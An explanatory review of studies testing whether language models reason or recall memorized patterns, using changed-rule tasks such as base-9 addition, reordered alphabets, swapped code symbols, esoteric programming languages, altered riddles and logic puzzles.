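This experiment identifies a weakness more directly than a low score does, because the hidden systems were equally new and difficult in both versions, but it covers only three models and two kinds of system. The researchers say that people do adapt their experiments, though they base this on a philosophical theory of inquiry and a human evaluation they call "primitive". More turns and a second attempt at each question improved average scores by more than 10% on the code, circuit and puzzle tasks, so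 the models could make some use of extra evidence.

### Problems with no known answer

Open mathematical problems rule out recall even more strictly, since a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has found. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The model may still have combined methods it had learned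 from published work, as mathematicians do. These results don't provide a measure of the performance gap, because there is no set of equally difficult familiar problems to compare them with. The failures also reveal little, since no one else had solved those problems either.

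## Familiar tasks under changed rules

To make a changed-rule task, researchers take something that models do well, such as addition, and change a single assumption. The task is therefore new in only one respect, unlike an open mathematical problem. They state the change, whereas the solver of an altered riddle has to notice it.

In 2023, GPT-4 often lost more than 30 points when a rule changed. Worked examples closed much of the gap in one task, and running code did so in another. Newer models still lose accuracy when familiar symbols get new meanings, but their largest reported gaps come from tasks that are also much harder.

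### Eleven tasks with one assumption changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known set of these tasks. One is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. Each place is worth nine times the place to its right, so nine is written 10. To add 27 and 62, the solver adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because it contains the digit 9.

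In another task, the model works out what a program prints in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. In a third task, the model judges whether a four-move chess opening is legal when the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares.

Another task changes a rule of the card game SET. Three cards normally form a set if, for each of four features (color, shape, shading and number), they are all the same or all different. Under the new rule, exactly two of the three must have the same number. The model is given two cards and has to find the third.

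The other tasks include drawing objects upside down, finding chords on a retuned guitar and reasoning from premises that contradict common sense. Later studies have applied the same idea to other logic puzzles, for example by swapping the roles of truth-telling knights and lying knaves.

A model could fail simply because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an understanding check, an easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked for the whole number after a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10.

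They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Output of a program, counting from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
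| SET, new rule for number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logic, premises against common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4 did little better after the knights and bishops swapped places. It always gave their positions correctly, so misunderstanding the rule can explain only a small part of its lower scores. Misunderstanding may explain more for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 fell from 54.0% to 10.6% on the programs, but it passed the check for counting from 1 only 26% of the time.

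The loss was smallest in the logic task, perhaps because a model can avoid the new rule with a simple substitution. If the changed premises are about headphones instead of dogs, the model can treat "headphones" as another word for dogs and reason as usual. No substitution this simple works for base 9 or ThonPy.

### Common and rare alternatives

Some of the changed rules are more common than others. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses bases 9 and 11. The table shows GPT-4's percent accuracy on two-digit addition.

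| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

When GPT-4 answered directly, it was much better at adding in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to the usual base 10. Adding in base 9 is hardly more difficult than adding in base 8, so the 59-point difference between them is good evidence that familiarity matters. It is better evidence than the gap between base 10 and the other bases, because bases 8 and 9 both depart from the usual rule.

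The pattern was weaker when the model wrote out its steps. Base 8 then led base 11 by less than 4 points, mainly because writing out the steps lowered the base 8 score by 22 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may have memorized answers without knowing how to derive them, in which case spelling out the steps could introduce mistakes.

GPT-4 also had to place objects on a map after the researchers redefined the compass directions. Its score fell from 98% to 71% when north and south changed places, and to 23% when east and west did. The two changes should be equally hard, since each reverses one axis. But some software for drawing charts measures height from the top down, so GPT-4 had probably seen the vertical axis reversed more often.

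The evidence from guitar chords is weaker. GPT-4 gave correct finger positions for 42.5% of chords in standard tuning. Drop-D, a popular tuning that lowers the deepest string from E to D, had the highest accuracy of the alternatives, at 25.8%. Accuracy in the four rarer tunings ranged from 10.0% to 24.2%. The test had 120 chords, so the difference between drop-D and the next-best alternative was only two chords.

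### What people would do

People also slow down and make mistakes under unfamiliar rules, so a lower score alone doesn't distinguish a model from a person. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse with limited time, but expect them to manage if they have time to think and correct themselves. This is a hypothesis, not a result of their experiments.

Some of the changed tasks may also be harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 uses one more digit symbol. In one task the model had to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. GPT-4's score fell from 64.3% to 44.9%, and the extra step could account for some of that drop.

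When the prompt included 16 solved base-9 sums, the gap between GPT-4's scores in base 9 and base 10 shrank from about 60 points to less than 12. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that further examples were adding little, but most of the gap had closed without any change to the model's parameters. This suggests that GPT-4 already had much of the necessary skill but had trouble applying it from a description alone, as many people do when learning a new procedure.

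There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so GPT-4's training data could have included every such sum in base 10. But with 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, the model is unlikely to have stored most of the answers. It still got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base 10, compared with 14.6% in base 9 and 9.1% in base 16. It had probably learned a routine for adding in base 10 that only partly carried over to other bases.

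Models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that some of the same skill applied to both. Wu and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models were merely reciting. The models they tested date from early 2023, before developers began training reasoning models.

### Puzzles in a reordered alphabet

The human scores missing from this debate came from a dispute over letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better than the students on most types of puzzle, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired the ability to reason by analogy without special training.

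The ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data, so GPT-3 may have relied on familiar sequences. In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West shuffled the alphabet to test this. Their version begins x y l k w b f z t n. If "b f z t" changes to "b f z n", the last letter has moved one place along in the shuffled order, and the solver has to make the same change to another group of letters.

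In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. They tested 136 people on the same kinds of puzzle as the models. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75.3% of the puzzles, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%.

People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models' scores fell, most sharply with the symbols. Wu and colleagues lacked this comparison. If the changed puzzles were simply harder, people should have lost accuracy too.

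The models also passed a comprehension check. GPT-4 named the next letter or symbol correctly at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time.

People and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. About 39% of people's wrong answers followed some other reasonable rule, such as "replace the last letter with e", compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes went back to the ordinary alphabet, which very few people did.

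### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models failed because of difficulty with counting rather than with analogy. They argued that the puzzles require working out each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run Python code and retested it on Hodel and West's alphabet. In half of the puzzles, letters were two places apart instead of one.

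GPT-4 used code without being told to, mostly to look up the letters' positions. In one puzzle, "q a h v" changes to "q a h m". The program showed that v was at position 15 and m at 17 (counting from 0), so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then correctly changed "k w b f" to "k w b t".

GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58%) this way, which was not significantly different from how the 196 human participants did. Hodel and West's puzzles were already online when GPT-4's training data was collected, but the model did almost as well with a newly shuffled alphabet.

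The journal version (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025), published under the same title, includes more controls. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code. The version that could run code scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to, so its higher score with code came from the code itself. Asking for a chain of thought helped, but GPT-4 still scored well below people. GPT-4 also identified the distance between two nearby letters correctly only 10.8% of the time.

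These scores are lower than those in Lewis and Mitchell's study partly because these puzzles used a fully shuffled alphabet and many of them skipped a letter.

The 58% average combines very different scores on different types of puzzle. With code, GPT-4 solved 53 of the 60 puzzles that involved moving a letter forward, moving one back or removing a repeated letter, but only 6 of the 40 that involved repairing or sorting a sequence.

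In 22 of those 34 failures, though, GPT-4 followed a reasonable alternative rule that fitted the example. For instance, when "x k l y w" changes to "x y l k w", the intended rule is to sort the letters into the shuffled alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

GPT-4 also failed 9 of the 10 puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. In those nine, it treated the letters as adjacent and did not use code to measure the distance between them. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle.

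In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) disagree that the puzzles require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter comes after b, not that b is the sixth letter, and GPT-4 could almost always name that letter when asked. They add that turning letters into numbers goes against the purpose of these puzzles, whose inventors wanted to study analogy without arithmetic. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones.

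In the code experiment, GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule once it had reliable letter positions, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized similar puzzles. But Lewis and Mitchell are right that being able to name the next letter should be enough to solve many of these puzzles. GPT-4 could do this when asked directly but often failed to use the ability while solving a puzzle, which is a weakness in combining steps as much as in counting.

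Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests asks the solver to fill in the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a pattern. In the original version, the missing cell is always at the bottom right. When the researchers put it in random places, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 correctly located the missing cell in all nine grids used to check its understanding. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its score.

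This drop may occur because a model writes text from left to right. When the last cell is missing, the model can continue the pattern, but when an earlier cell is missing, it has to work back from what follows. It couldn't do this in writing because the prompt called for only a brief answer. A problem with counting alphabet positions can't explain the drop.

People's advantage also shrank on harder letter puzzles. When puzzles combined three complications, such as reversed order and extra letters between the others, people solved 26.0% and GPT-4 solved 19.5%. Lewis and Mitchell chose not to test chain-of-thought prompts or reasoning models, so their results show what models could do with a simple prompt in 2023 and 2024.

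### When a plus sign means minus

Newer studies have mostly moved to programming, where researchers can write down every rule exactly. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models programs in a simplified version of C, along with a complete set of formal rules for running them. The main task was to predict the variables' final values.

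In one version, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction and < meant "greater than". If x is 5 and y is 3, then x + y is 2. In the other, they replaced the usual symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which is very rare in training data. The first version tests whether a model can override a symbol's usual meaning, while the second removes the familiar symbol, so the model has only the written rule to follow.

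Under the standard rules, the best models predicted up to 90% of the final values correctly. Changed rules and more complex programs lowered scores by as much as 40 to 60 points, so that range doesn't isolate the effect of the changed rules. The median program had 19 lines in the human-written set and 794 in the most complex set, which was automatically generated. Errors build up over a long calculation whatever the symbols mean, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Even the best models recorded every step correctly no more than 35% of the time.

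A programmer who has read + as addition for years would probably also make occasional mistakes over hundreds of lines with swapped symbols. But a careful programmer could first translate the program into ordinary C and then run it as usual, and a reasoning model has room to do the same in its chain of thought.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether the length of the task was the cause. They asked only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The errors were simple, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. Under the swapped rules, * means division, so the solver has to look for a zero after * instead of after /.

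The open coding models in the study still did especially poorly with swapped or unfamiliar symbols, and they got worse as programs became more complex. Long answers therefore can't be the only cause of the earlier drops. The study did not include the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show whether they have the same difficulty with the shorter task.

Reinforcement learning, which is used to train reasoning models, doesn't automatically fix the problem either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained this way on problems whose rules contradict known facts. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Both models are tiny by current standards, and small models lost more than large ones when researchers reworded competition problems.

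None of these studies repeats the 2023 tasks, so they can't show how much of GPT-4's loss in base 9 or ThonPy remains in newer models. They do suggest that models still don't always follow a clearly stated rule, at least when the program is long or the model is small.

### Programming in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) shows the largest recent gap. Models had to write programs in five languages invented as jokes or challenges. The same 80 problems were used in every language, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the best score was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4.

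The table shows GPT-5.4's scores, in percent, when it could run its program, see the errors and try again, with up to five attempts in all. The middle column gives the number of projects tagged with the language's name on the code-sharing site GitHub, where Python has 684,596.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
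| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap largely to the shortage of training examples. However, the scores don't consistently rise with the number of projects in each language. GPT-5.4 did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many projects, and it solved no problems in Whitespace, which also has more projects than Befunge-98. The design of each language evidently matters too.

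The researchers acknowledge that these languages are difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands. Four move along a row of memory cells or change a cell's value by one, and the other four handle input, output and loops. A program reads its input one character at a time, so to add 12 and 30 it must turn the digits into numbers, count one cell down while counting another up, and turn the total back into digits. Python does this in one short line. An experienced programmer would also find the problem far harder in Brainfuck, so the 89-point gap reflects much more than unfamiliarity.

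In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 solved nine of the 20 easiest problems and none of the harder ones. No model solved any of the medium problems, such as shifting each letter of a message by a fixed number of places. The researchers limited replies to 32,000 tokens, so some attempts may also have been cut off before they were finished.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs with valid syntax, but many of them did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run. Whitespace recognizes only spaces, tabs and line breaks, but models often included visible characters, even though the full documentation in the prompt gave this rule.

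Three worked examples raised scores by less than one point on average, whereas 16 examples had raised GPT-4's score in base 9 by about 50 points. A possible explanation is that base 9 needs only a small adjustment to a routine the model already has, while a program in Unlambda or Whitespace has to be built from operations with no close counterpart in Python. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study that fits this explanation. It used languages derived from Python, and worked examples raised accuracy in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

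## Unusual everyday situations and altered well-known puzzles

A prompt that asks for addition in base 9 includes the unusual rule, but outside such tests people often have to notice for themselves that a situation is odd or that a familiar question has changed. Language models often miss the change and answer the familiar question, and models from 2026 still do this, at least when they reply without a long chain of thought. Some of these errors may be sensible corrections of an apparent typo, but telling models that the question contained no mistakes removed only a small part of the drop in scores.

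### Explaining unlikely events

*UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can explain improbable events. The model reads a short context and an unlikely outcome, then writes an explanation that would make the outcome likely. In one example, Cameron tries sushi for the first time and dislikes it, but wants to stay and eat more. One explanation is that Cameron doesn't want to disappoint a partner who was excited about sharing the meal.

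About half of the 20,947 outcomes come from wrong answers in multiple-choice tests, which are improbable by design. SocialIQA, a test about social situations, has two wrong answers per question. The researchers used GPT-3 to pick the less likely one and had a language model combine it with the question into a statement. They also took the wrong endings from ROCStories, which gives each four-sentence story a right and a wrong ending. GPT-4 wrote the other half of the outcomes, all for SocialIQA contexts.

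Raters then compared explanations from several sources with GPT-4's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they judged each source's explanations better or worse than GPT-4's. The rest were ties.

| Explanation | Social situations, better / worse | Stories, better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 30.8 / 32.4 | 19.2 / 42.6 |
| Written by people, expanded by GPT-4 | 43.2 / 20.0 | 28.4 / 23.0 |
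| Written by GPT-4, expanded by GPT-4 | 33.8 / 21.2 | 26.4 / 28.2 |

With ties included, the figures for people's explanations of the stories add up to 111%, so at least one of them is wrong.

People's explanations tended to be plausible but leave gaps. In one story, the electricity fails at a concert, but people end up dancing in a well-lit room. A paid worker wrote only that they found the light switch. GPT-4 proposed that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight, which is more detailed but less likely. When GPT-4 expanded the worker's idea, it wrote that the band's manager found the circuit breaker and restored the power.

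The expanded explanations were also two to three times as long as GPT-4's own, which may have swayed the raters. The workers had received fuller instructions than GPT-4. When GPT-4 got the same instructions, raters still preferred the expanded human explanations for the social situations, by 44% to 21%, but the two kinds of explanation tied on the stories.

Smaller models did worse. After fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations, Meta's LLaMA-7B beat GPT-4 in 13% of the stories and lost in 52%. GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, won 6% and lost 72%.

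Zhao and colleagues tried to improve GPT-2-XL with imitation learning, in which a weaker model learns from an expert, here GPT-4. Ordinary fine-tuning is a simple form of imitation learning, but it shows the model only good explanations, so the model never learns to recover when its own explanation starts badly. In one alternative, GPT-2-XL wrote the opening words, GPT-4 finished the explanation, and GPT-2-XL trained on the result, with longer openings each round. The other method used a fixed set of GPT-4 explanations and also made GPT-2-XL's own attempts less probable.

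On the stories, the first method raised GPT-2-XL's wins from 6% to 17% and the second raised them to 12%. Losses fell from 72% to 67% with the first method and to 64% with the second. On social situations, the first method left losses almost unchanged and the second raised them from 49% to 57%. Both methods consistently reduce losses, according to the paper's abstract, but these results contradict that. Each figure is based on only 100 examples, so changes of a few points could easily be due to chance.

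These percentages measure which explanation raters preferred, so they can't be compared directly with a drop in accuracy. They also don't show that unusual events were the main difficulty, because GPT-2-XL lost to GPT-4 almost as often, 67% of the time, on a similar test about everyday events.

### Counting Alice's sisters

A question with one correct answer makes errors easier to identify. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models that Alice has four sisters and one brother, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers used four versions of the question with different small numbers, each in three prompt styles, and ran every combination at least 30 times.

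GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most models scored below 20%. The typical wrong answer was four, the number of Alice's own sisters. The models seem to have answered an easier question rather than a memorized one, since the sibling question is not an altered version of a famous puzzle.

Changing the numbers in the problem affected accuracy more than it should have. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

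Three control questions were about the same family. One was how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. Most models got nearly all of these right, including some that had scored zero on the original. They could therefore count Alice as a girl when asked directly, but often failed to count her as her brother's sister.

Later models did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview was almost always right, even on a harder version about cousins, though its accuracy fell below 80% on a question about overlapping circles of colleagues.

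Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the question. It was right almost every time on three of the four versions, but did much worse on a similar question. In that one, the solver must work out how many brothers Alice has if she has three sisters and her brother Bob has six brothers. The answer is seven. The researchers suspected that the model had trained on the published question. To test whether such training could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the question about Alice and Bob. This result makes their suspicion plausible but does not prove it.

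### School problems with one phrase changed

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a Chinese test that makes small changes to familiar problems. In one original problem, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours with a 3 km/h current, and the solver must find how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours.

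In the altered problem, the boat drifts downstream at the speed of the current and covers 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 still answered 12.

Seventeen people collected brain teasers and children's puzzles and changed as few words as possible, so that each altered problem needed a different method and had one reasonable answer. They made 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. The table gives percent accuracy on the text problems. For the last column, the researchers warned the model that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the literal wording.

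| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 |

The average gap across all the models was 52 points. The gap is somewhat larger because the researchers chose originals that leading models could solve, but the scores on the altered problems are low regardless. Reasoning models had little advantage on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 26.8% without a long chain of thought and 25.1% with one.

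### Did the models assume a typo?

A person who reads a slightly odd version of a well-known problem may reasonably assume that the writer made a mistake, and answer the usual version instead. In another RoR-Bench problem, for example, two cars leave different cities and drive away from each other, and the solver has to say when they will meet. The official answer is that they never will, but a helpful reader might suppose that the writer meant them to drive towards each other.

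The warning tests this objection fairly directly. It reduced the average gap only from 52 to 47 points, so typo correction probably explains a small part of the drop. However, the warning left out that the problem was an altered version of a familiar one. Stronger hints helped more. o1's score rose to 49.4% when the prompt contained the warning along with the original problem and its solution, and to 43.9% when it contained five other altered problems with their solutions but no warning. Both scores are far below its 86.1% on the original problems.

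A reader who suspects a typo can also say so, but o1 added the drifting boat's own speed to the current's without mentioning that the boat was drifting. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes similar behavior in other reasoning models, which could follow unusual instructions but kept returning to familiar solutions.

The objection is more convincing for the 32 altered text problems that have no solution, since people normally expect a school problem to have one. GPT-4.5 identified only 13% of these as unsolvable. With the warning and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, it identified 58%, so it could often detect the flaw but had answered as if a solution existed. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3% to 11%.

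Taking every word literally also causes mistakes. The warning lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The model refused to answer whether a coin game was fair because the problem did not define fairness.

Some of the official answers may also be open to dispute, as with the ambiguous distractors added to GSM8K questions. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the replies and had to tell it not to question the official answers. They attribute this to the same fault in GPT-4o, but it could also mean that some of the altered problems look like mistakes.

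### Famous puzzles made easy

An altered puzzle may be harder than the original, so Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 famous puzzles trivial instead in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The solver must say whether all the chameleons can end up the same color. They can't, although proving it takes some thought. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet a different yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

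OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6% of the famous puzzles and 74.2% of the easy versions, while GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams. The table shows accuracy in percent on these 64 puzzles.

| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
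|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

Every model did better once the puzzle no longer resembled the famous one. For o3 the difference was about three puzzles, too few to mean much, but for GPT-4o it was 19 points. The logic stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the improvement. The new setting removes both the cue for a memorized solution and any reason to suspect a typo, so either could explain it. The chameleon puzzle is better evidence of recall, because 15 is as sensible a number as 13 and wouldn't look like a typo.

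The written solutions also suggest that the models were recalling the original puzzles. GPT-4o included irrelevant material from the original puzzle in 76 of its 97 solutions, and o1 did so in 38. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the proof for the famous version instead of simply pairing up the purple and yellow chameleons.

### Riddles without a trick

Models from 2026 show the same weakness. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people.

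The researchers gave both sets to nine models and 100 people. They accepted unexpected answers that made logical sense. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Solver | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. Memory of the original riddles seems to have contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 43% of the originals almost word for word when given the first 40% of the text. Across the models, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to fail the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered just as many riddles and still solved 86% of the altered ones, so knowing the original doesn't necessarily mislead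 a model.

A question that ends "How is this possible?" suggests a trick, and most such questions online have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick may be statistically rational, but reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular question needed one. People's high scores support this reply. But the comparison favors people in one respect, because the researchers excluded answers from anyone who already knew the riddle, and people who remember the original might also be fooled.

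The models were tested with their reasoning modes off and told to give only an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The scores therefore reflect quick responses, and may understate what the models can do with a long chain of thought.

### Walking to the car wash

Another question spread online in early 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), it began with a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *BrainBench* (2026) describes a later test by the company Opper AI, in which most of 53 models made the same mistake.

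A model's answer to one question is little evidence of its general ability, and can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts of a follow-up test when given short instructions for structuring its reasoning. When the same instructions were part of two longer prompts, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

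Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a much larger test from this idea. Each of its 1,145 requests is for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. The requests include numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. To pass, the model must point out the problem and not give a plan that ignores it. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 45.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 14.4%.

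The researchers tried each request on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote others to hide the problem better, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The marking was also strict. GPT-5.5 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 21.7% of its replies, and carried out the task without raising the problem in 32.4%.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the common sense they need but fail to apply it. When asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models often answered correctly. However, these were cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and complied anyway, so it is not surprising that it knew the fact. Wu and colleagues also found that short additions to the prompt closed much of the gap without further training, which is better evidence for their claim.

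## Training on the test questions or close copies

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a commercial model has trained on a particular riddle or test question. Researchers can instead add the questions to a model's training data and measure what changes. In such experiments, scores on those questions rose by between about 11 and nearly 100 points. In the two experiments below that also tested altered versions of the questions, none of the gain carried over. But training on a set of puzzles can also teach a model to solve new ones, so signs of memorization don't rule out real skill.

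### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a classic logic puzzle in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. In one puzzle, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning that they are both knights or both knaves.

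Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, Jacob's claim that he and Oliver are the same kind is false, but knights don't lie. If Jacob is a knave, his claim is true, but knaves don't tell the truth. Oliver must therefore be a knight, so his statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

A program generates these puzzles, which involve two to eight people. It gives each person a random statement built from simple claims with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". A solver then tries every combination of knights and knaves (256 for eight people) and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one fits. The program can also write a worked solution, which assumes a role for one person at a time and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

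To make a variant, the program replaces one person's statement or a single claim within it. For example, if Oliver now says that Jacob is a knight instead of a knave, both turn out to be knights. The new puzzle must have exactly one solution, different from the original one, so a model that repeats the memorized answer will be wrong. The number of people and the kinds of statement stay the same, which should keep the difficulty similar. Other variants change only the wording, by using unusual names, reordering the statements or replacing "knights and knaves" with "saints and sinners".

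### The memorization score

Xie and colleagues combine two signs of memorization, high accuracy on the original puzzles and failure on slightly altered ones:

memorization score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 95 out of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those after the change. The consistency ratio is 60/95, or about 0.63, and the score is 0.95 × (1 − 60/95) = 0.35. This score means that the model solved 35 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

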